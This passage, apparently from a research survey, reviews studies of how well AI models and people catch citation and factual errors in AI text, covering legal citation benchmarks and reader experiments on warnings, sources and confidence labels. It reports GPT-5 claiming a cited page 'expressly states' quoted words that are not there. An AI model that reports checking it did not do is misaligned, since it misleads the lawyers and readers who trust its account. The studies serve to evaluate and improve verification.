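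Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 300 of the biographies in two ways. For the ordinary score, any page about a person of that name could support a statement. For the other score, the annotators grouped the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person and checked each group against a single person's page.

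| Model | Ordinary score | Score when grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the ordinary accuracy score but lower on the grouped one. An automatic version of the grouped score showed only about half the drop that the annotators found for Llama. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well mix up namesakes less often. But a checker that looks at each statement separately will miss the mix-up whichever model wrote the text.

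True facts can combine into a false claim even without a shared name. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a test of this kind of error, using summaries of books and television episodes altered so that each claim stays correct but the story as a whole is wrong.

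### Finding the source

Some tools make sure that every cited source is real. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian aarontay (2025) describes how an academic search tool can do this by giving every stored passage a code. The model writes only the code after its claim. Ordinary software then confirms that the code belongs to a passage the tool retrieved, and replaces it with the full reference. The model never writes a title or an author, so it can't invent one. But it can still put the code of a real passage after a claim that the passage doesn't support.

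Searching the open web can fail even to establish whether a paper exists. aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a paper that does not exist. ChatGPT replied that the paper was real and pointed to a web page that had cited it. The nonexistent paper already had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

Finding the right court decision is harder still. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested models that had to find the decisions themselves. Most of the test material came from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, in which they planted errors. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 (August 2025 version) found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers.

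Missing information partly explains the low figure for pages. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only the paid databases Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers.

Gaps in a database also cause false alarms. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere before deciding.

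The newest model tested was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, which ran inside the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

| Checker | Share of planted errors found | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Opus 4.8 with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search found more errors than Opus 4.8, but most of its flags were wrong. Opus 4.8 missed more than a third of the errors but raised far fewer false alarms. A few of the flags counted as wrong were right, because the checkers also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

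These excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each. In a review of some of GPT-5's misses, 36.7% happened because the model ran out of steps. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations.

### Finding the passage

A checker that has the right document must still read the right part of it. SAFE, a widely used method from 2024, reads only the snippets that a search engine displays. The evidence that settles the claim may be in a table or footnote that no snippet includes. A vague snippet may also seem to confirm a false claim.

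Fan and colleagues designed the automatic judge for *HalluHard* to avoid this. It opens the whole web page or PDF, cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. If those blocks don't settle the question, it searches again. On verdicts about content, SAFE agreed with the study's two postgraduate students 81.8% of the time, about six points less than this judge did. The students, who read the papers themselves, agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

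The models that write the answers also have trouble finding the right passage. Web search greatly reduced their bad references, but many claims about real sources were still unsupported. The next table shows the share of claims in each subject that failed either check. GPT-5.2 was in reasoning mode.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
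| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |

On legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the problem, at least for research questions, is that the models found links to PDFs but could not open them. A model that can read a paper's title but not its contents can cite it correctly and still describe it wrongly. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopaedias that are easier to open and read. Both models date from late 2025.

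Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

### The right case and the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, removed the searching altogether by giving the model the text of the cited page. The study started with real citations from court opinions (about 2,000) and lawyers' briefs (about 750). It used only citations that directly support a legal statement, and altered them at three levels of difficulty:

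- *Easy.* An unrelated case replaces the cited one.
- *Medium.* Another case from earlier in the same opinion replaces the cited one. The briefs came without their earlier paragraphs, so this level covers only court opinions.
- *Hard.* The case stays the same and only the page number changes.

Verma gave each model the paragraph and the cited page, or the whole case if the citation specified no page, and asked whether the citation supported the statement and why. Verma tested thirteen models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations.

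They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. At the hard level, they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows half of the configurations. "False alarms" are valid citations that the model rejected.

| Model | Medium errors caught, opinions | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
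|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

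GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, partly because it rejected so much, including a third of the valid citations. Opus 4.6 rarely rejected a valid citation but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages. Newer or larger models were not reliably better, although extended reasoning clearly improved GPT-5.4. These models date from 2024 to early 2026, and all now have stronger successors.

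Some of the planted errors may not have been errors, because a neighbouring page can make the same point. Three legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with the study's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The true detection rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table.

#### The casino page

One hard example concerns a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's casino in Atlantic City. A later opinion quotes it for the principle that courts must read statements in context. The quotation is on page 364, and Verma changed the page number to 371. Page 371 describes the competition among Atlantic City's casinos, and the quoted words don't appear there.

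GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" that one must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, and put this in quotation marks as if it came from the page. For about two thirds of the wrong pages GPT-5 missed, its explanation also said that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would think someone had checked the page.

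Verma concludes that the models accept a page because it deals with the right topic. They may also rely on memory. In another example, GPT-5 accepted page 2355 of a Supreme Court decision on age discrimination and quoted the rule that a worker must prove that age was the "but-for" cause of the employer's action. The Court did decide this, but the correct page was 2352. GPT-5 may have recalled the rule from training and reported it as something it had just read. The study did not test this explanation.

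Many of the hard examples included a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were not on the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search would have caught nearly all the errors it missed.

#### Stricter instructions

Verma then rewrote the instructions. The new version told the model to confirm that any quoted words were on the page, to distinguish the topic from the specific claim, and not to assert that the page "expressly states" something unless it did. It also included an example of a page from the right case that did not support the claim. For court opinions, the results changed as follows:

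| Model | Wrong pages caught, before | After | False alarms, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 66.2% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

Every configuration caught more wrong pages but raised more false alarms. In Verma's summary, the instructions made models more sceptical but not more selective. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well but seems too harsh on Opus 4.6, which caught 15 more wrong pages per hundred and wrongly rejected only one more valid citation per hundred.

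### Judging with the whole decision in view

A second study of legal claims had much more encouraging results. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a test built from 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case decided. An AI model wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, and false versions of these brought the total to 3,396.

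Seven models read each claim together with the whole decision and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found. The table shows how often they chose the right label for each kind of false claim, averaged over the models.

| What is wrong with the claim | Does the decision contradict it? | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Changed condition ("admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of") | Yes | 97% |
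| Reversed outcome ("affirmed" becomes "reversed") | Yes | 96% |
| Another person or statute from the same decision | Yes | 91% |
| Majority's holding credited to the dissent, or the other way round | Yes | 86% |
| Plausible detail that the decision does not give | No | 81% |
| Argument that the court supposedly declined to address, but that never came up | No | 80% |
| Relevant earlier case that the decision does not cite | No | 72% |

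Models accepted as supported 15.4% of the claims that were absent from the source, but only 4.3% of the claims that the source contradicted. Much of this gap comes from one old model, Llama 3.3 70B from late 2024, which accepted 48.8% of the absent claims. Without it, the average for absent claims falls to 9.9%, while the average for contradicted claims stays at 4.3%.

The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from late 2025, accepted under 4% of each kind. It had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the real examples the test is based on, and seem to have used it to write the claims too.

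Some of the absent claims are true. One describes an appeal against a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured, but the decision gives only the number of the section that creates this offence. Models often labelled the claim as supported, which PARCEL counts as an error because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer who knows the statute might well label it the same way.

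### Why the two studies look so different

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. In PARCEL, it labelled 91% of reversed outcomes correctly and accepted only 12% of absent claims. In Verma's study of court opinions, it accepted 41% of the wrong pages under the ordinary instructions.

One difference between the tasks is whether the text contradicts the claim. When PARCEL reverses an outcome, the model is given a decision with a sentence that contradicts the claim. When Verma changes a page number, the claim is usually still true of the case but doesn't appear on the cited page, so the model has no contradiction to find. A wrong page is therefore more like PARCEL's absent claims, which were also harder for the models.

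A model may also remember that a well-known case supports the claim, which is less likely with PARCEL's recent decisions. PARCEL also offered "not found" as an answer, which may have prompted the models to consider it, while Verma asked for a yes or a no. PARCEL's claims are short and separate, whereas Verma's are part of real legal paragraphs. Neither study measures how much each difference matters.

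PARCEL is probably the better guide for a misdescribed holding, as long as the checker has found the right decision and can read all of it. Verma's figures are more relevant to a wrong locator. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 also caught far more misrepresented decisions than wrong page numbers.

A wrong page number attached to a true claim may do little harm by itself. Models' failure to notice it is more worrying, because a checker that accepts a page for being on the right topic may also accept a false claim on that topic. These tests mostly used planted errors, and errors that models make on their own could be easier or harder to catch.

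### What two checks leave behind

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims, of which 940 are true, 20 are fabrications and 40 are correct-entity errors. Its error rate is 6%.

An existence check catches 19 of the fabrications, and the writer removes them. That leaves 41 errors in 981 claims, or 4.2%. Even a perfect existence check would leave 40 errors in 980 claims, or 4.1%.

A support check then covers the remaining claims. If it detects 60% of the correct-entity errors, wrongly flags 13% of the true claims, and misses the last fabrication, it flags 24 errors and about 122 true claims. The two percentages are roughly the rates of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on Verma's wrong pages in court opinions. If the writer deletes everything flagged, about 17 errors remain in 835 claims, or 2%.

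The same calculation with other rates from these studies gives very different results:

| Rates taken from | Detection | False alarms | Errors flagged | True claims flagged | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, ordinary instructions | 60% | 13% | 24 | 122 | 17 of 835 (2.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter instructions | 73% | 19.5% | 29 | 183 | 12 of 769 (1.6%) |
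| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter instructions | 51.5% | 5.1% | 21 | 48 | 20 of 912 (2.2%) |
| PARCEL average, reversed outcomes | 96% | 2.2% | 38 | 21 | 3 of 922 (0.3%) |

Opus 4.6 with the stricter instructions leaves only slightly more errors than GPT-5.4 with the ordinary instructions, and it flags 74 fewer true claims. The last row is the most optimistic because it assumes that all 40 errors are as easy to catch as PARCEL's reversals.

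In the first row, only 24 of the 146 flags are right, about one in six. This share depends on how common errors are, as well as on the checker. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error, so if a checker had the same detection and false alarm rates on a text with few errors, a smaller share of its flags would be right.

Deleting every flagged claim would remove 122 true claims along with 24 false ones. It makes more sense for a person to check the flagged claims against their sources and correct the errors. That would leave the 17 errors the software did not flag, or 1.7% of the 981 claims. The students who checked claims for Fan and colleagues needed about five minutes for each. At that speed, checking the 146 flagged claims would take about 12 hours, compared with 82 hours for all 981.

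## What makes people more likely to catch the error

When software flags a claim, a person still has to decide whether it is wrong. Researchers have tested whether sources, warnings and other aids help. The results are easy to misread, because people who become more suspicious of every claim will catch more errors but also reject more true claims.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people took advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The ratio works like this:

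errors added / errors corrected = (0.75 × share of right answers overridden) / (0.25 × share of wrong answers corrected)

For the ratio to exceed 2, the share of wrong answers people corrected must have been less than 1.5 times the share of right answers they overrode. Changing how the AI presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

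### Knowing the exact fact

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments for 23 experienced trivia players. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

Teams that started with the right answer kept it 98% of the time. In about half of all cases, a team had no answer or wasn't confident in one, and it then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases.

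Catching an AI's error seems to depend on knowing the particular fact rather than on being good at trivia in general. Some strong trivia teams rejected too many of the AI's right answers, and some weak teams accepted too many wrong ones, though with only nine teams this is weak evidence. A doctor who understands enzyme inducers but has never looked up apixaban may be little better at catching an error about it than a team without an answer.

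People who don't know the fact have to judge an answer by other signs. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the users who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor content quality. A correct-entity error in a well-written answer doesn't have that sign.

### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations together. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

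| What people saw | People who answered correctly when the AI was wrong | People who answered correctly when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. All the scores in the middle column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

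The display that best helps people catch errors does not always produce the highest overall accuracy. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer about 77% of questions correctly with sources and explanations, and 71% with sources alone. A company that measured only overall accuracy would keep the explanations, even though users would miss more of the AI's errors with them.

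#### Do people open the sources?

In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly more often (37.0% of the time) than people who had links but didn't open them (24.2%), though some of that difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. People who opened a source were still wrong most of the time in these cases, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

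People check less when nobody is watching. In an earlier part of the same study, 16 people who talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

People check sources even less in everyday use. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above some search results. The count covers only the first three sources, and many of those searches were probably too trivial to need checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any chatbot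 tested. Most users were still satisfied with the answers.

Putting the evidence next to the claim may work better than a link. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim about data. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when they saw these citations than when they saw the program code or no explanation. Participants in another study, described below, asked for excerpts so they wouldn't have to read a whole page.

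But evidence that is easier to check can also make an answer more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Some answers had highlights that linked each step to the supporting facts in the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds, but also made students more likely to believe the answer was right.

### A second answer that disagrees

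People may be more likely to catch an error when the answer contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one response included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 16.7% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

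When both AI systems in the quiz tournament gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one system was right. A second opinion was most harmful when one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. In those cases, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that one dissenter on a panel of AI advisers made people more likely to keep their own correct answer. It didn't necessarily make them more accurate overall, because disagreement also led them to ignore a majority that was right. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found that showing people several responses from one model had no significant effect on how reliable they thought the model was. Some people compared the responses to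 check them, but others took the differences as a sign of broad knowledge.

A conflict therefore helps mainly if the reader goes on to find out which answer is right.

### Highlights and statements of doubt

Highlighting the words a model was least sure of should direct readers to the error. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model. The model got four right and four wrong. One group did not see the model's uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms.

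| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 52.8% | 82.0% |
| One score for the whole answer | 43.7% | 76.8% |
| A score for each step of reasoning | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Highlighted words | 41.7% | 88.1% |

Highlighted words made people agree with the model more often overall. The study found no clear evidence that any of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Scores for each step also reduced checking. People who saw them searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people who did not.

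This may be because highlights make the other words look safe. The highlights were also imperfect, since they relied on the probability of each word, which can be low simply because the model had several good ways to phrase something. The experiment tested the signals that current methods provide, and highlights that reliably marked the false detail might do much better.

#### What readers make of a confidence label

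In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer. One of the wrong answers contained a correct-entity error. It gave the typical starting dose of labetalol, a real drug for high blood pressure, as 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg. Some people also saw a confidence label, a percentage or source icons.

People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. Readers therefore respond to stated confidence, but only slightly. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so the test does not show how much a well-calibrated label would help.

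Eight people interviewed for the same study disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked.

How a model words its uncertainty also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

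#### Doubting one detail

A single score for an answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. A model asked about fair use could instead reply: "American copyright law allows fair use. I think the section is 107, but I haven't confirmed the number." The reader then knows what to look up and has no reason to distrust the rest.

This only works if the model's doubt is about the detail that is wrong, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Obeso and colleagues found that models are poor at spotting hallucinations in sentences from their own long answers. Models' confidence in whole answers is also unreliable. Teams in the quiz tournament rarely relied on confidence scores, but when they chose an answer by its score, they were right 52.3% of the time. These results come from older models, and none of the experiments here compared doubt about one detail with doubt about the whole answer.

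The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave, ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favors hedging when a model is uncertain, but it applies to whole answers rather than to the individual claims in them.

A model can also quote the passage it relied on, but it may invent the quotation. GPT-5 sometimes told Verma that a page "expressly states" words that were not there. It is safer to have ordinary software copy the passage from the source, so that the model never writes the quotation.

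The third option is to leave out a section number that the model can't confirm. "The Copyright Act allows fair use" is less convenient than a full citation because the reader has to find the right section, but it doesn't send them to section 106 by mistake. Instructions alone may not be enough, since LegalCiteBench found that some models told not to guess still named a case in most of their failures.

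Readers can help a model correct an error by pointing to it, even if they don't give the right answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash tried to repair responses with planted errors. With no feedback, it fixed 75.0% of swapped entities and 83.3% of one type of reversal. With a short reply that pointed to the problem without giving the right answer, it fixed 84.4% and 93.5%. These responses all contained errors, so the figures don't measure how often a model would wrongly change a true detail that a user questioned.

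### Warnings

Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Nahar, Seo and colleagues tested such a notice in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) on 419 people, who each rated 18 answers. A third of the answers were true, a third had subtle errors and a third had obvious ones. In one example about colour, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the obvious version changed it to neon green.

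| Type of answer | Errors detected without a warning | Errors detected with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle error | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Obvious error | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning had no significant effect on ratings of true answers, so it didn't simply make people suspicious of everything. It is one of the few measures here that helped people tell true from false, but they still missed about two thirds of the subtle errors. The warning was also new to participants, while regular users see the same notice every day and may stop reading it. The study didn't test whether the effect lasts.

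### Time pressure

People seem to use AI advice less well when they are rushed, though the effects are modest. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The threat of losing money also made them worse at this, even though they spent 40% longer on their first decision. Financial incentives also did little to help people notice distorted questions in the Moses experiments.

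*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) found a similar pattern in medicine. When people followed bad advice from the AI, their answers were off by an average of 19.4 without time pressure and 27.8 with it. But time pressure had no significant effect on performance overall, so this result is only suggestive.

### How rare the errors are

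People who search images for a target, such as a weapon in a scan of a bag, miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images for AI systems also missed a larger share of targets, and raised fewer false alarms, as the targets became rarer. In one version, where 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

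Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but it did not reduce misses when 10% of the items were targets. If most people miss a target, a majority vote will miss it too. Adding a second or third reviewer may therefore help less than expected when factual errors are rare.

It isn't clear whether readers also miss more errors when errors are rare. None of the experiments described here varied how often AI text was wrong. Readers might show a similar effect, since someone who has found twenty claims correct has less reason to check the next one. But people labelling images look for the target every time, while most readers of AI text aren't looking for errors. They may already miss so many that rarity makes little difference.

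If the effect carries over, the detection rates above are probably too high for ordinary use, because half of the AI answers were wrong in two of the experiments and two thirds were wrong in the test of warnings. Better models would then make each remaining error harder to catch, but readers could still miss fewer errors overall. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 claims and readers miss half, or 30. If a better model makes 10 errors and readers miss three quarters, they miss only 7 or 8.

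### Looking up the answer first

A reader can check a model's claim that rifampin raises the level of apixaban by judging whether the sentence sounds right. Another way is to open the apixaban label before reading the model's version, write down the label's guidance on rifampin ("lowers the level, avoid"), and then compare the two.

A reader who sees "section 106 of the Copyright Act" cited for fair use may accept it because it looks like a normal citation. A reader who first searches the Act's table of contents for "fair use" will find section 107 and notice the difference.

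The second method should help because the reader compares two specific answers instead of relying on a general impression, so a near match is no longer enough. It also keeps the model's mistake out of the search, so the reader doesn't go through the rifampin label looking for "bleeding".

Experiments support this only indirectly. The closest experiment is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who instead worked on smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this pattern.

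Players in the quiz tournament also answered before seeing the AI's answers, and those who were right rarely changed their minds. But no comparison group saw the AI's answers first, and the players answered from memory. Nobody in these studies looked up a source before reading the claim, so it is a reasonable but untested inference that doing so would help people catch errors about drugs and statutes.

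Answering first is also risky because people can hold on to a wrong first answer, especially when something seems to confirm it, as the tournament showed. A reader who misreads the label could then reject a correct claim from the model.

Readers often need the model to identify the relevant drug or law, so they can't look everything up beforehand. They can still turn the model's claim into a neutral question, such as "What does rifampin do to the level of apixaban?", and answer it from the drug label without looking back at the claim.

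### Is checking worth the time?

Opening a source is fairly quick when the question is simple. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent 2.1 minutes on a question, while those who had links but didn't open them spent 1.1 minutes. Research papers take longer. The students who worked with Fan and colleagues spent about five minutes on each claim.

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it, so a model can save time even when a person has to check everything. It could take an hour to work out which statute governs a dispute, but only a minute to read the section that a model suggests. For some tasks, such as the draft replies to patients described earlier, the checking may take as much time as the model saves.

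Most people already check selectively. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 14 respondents said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. About 39% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to check.

#### Checking by consequence

A check is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

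Suppose 4% of claims are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each check takes five minutes. Checking saves time on average if an uncaught error would create more than 5/(0.04 × 0.8), or about 156, minutes of work. By that measure, checking is clearly worthwhile for a filing deadline but not for a film director's name in a casual conversation. A medicine dose needs checking even if errors are much rarer, because a wrong dose can cause serious harm.

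This approach is weak because it relies on people recognising which claims matter. They may not realise that a missing exception matters, because the answer never mentions it.

#### Checking the details most likely to be wrong

Readers can also focus on the parts of a claim that tend to be wrong. For a drug, these include the direction of an interaction, the dose, and the conditions that make the drug unsafe. For a court case, they include what the court decided, rather than what one side argued, and whether a later court overruled the decision. Names usually need less attention because software can check them.

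If a text has ten details and a reader checks only the three most likely to be wrong, they have 70% fewer details to check. Whether those three include most of the errors depends on the subject and the model. None of these studies tested whether such a checklist helps readers, and the advice will become outdated as models improve on some details more than others.

#### Using a database

For facts that come up often, a structured database may be the best way to make checking easier, because the reader doesn't have to search a long document or judge whether a passage supports a sentence. A drug interaction checker, for example, lists each pair of interacting drugs with the severity and often the direction of the effect. The model can draft the explanation while ordinary software supplies the dose or section number from the database.

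Databases have gaps and mistakes too. A rule for a whole class of drugs may miss an exception, as with clarithromycin and apixaban, and a free collection of court opinions may lack page numbers. If the database has no entry, the software should leave the detail blank or send the reader to the source, because a model that fills it in from memory may get it wrong.
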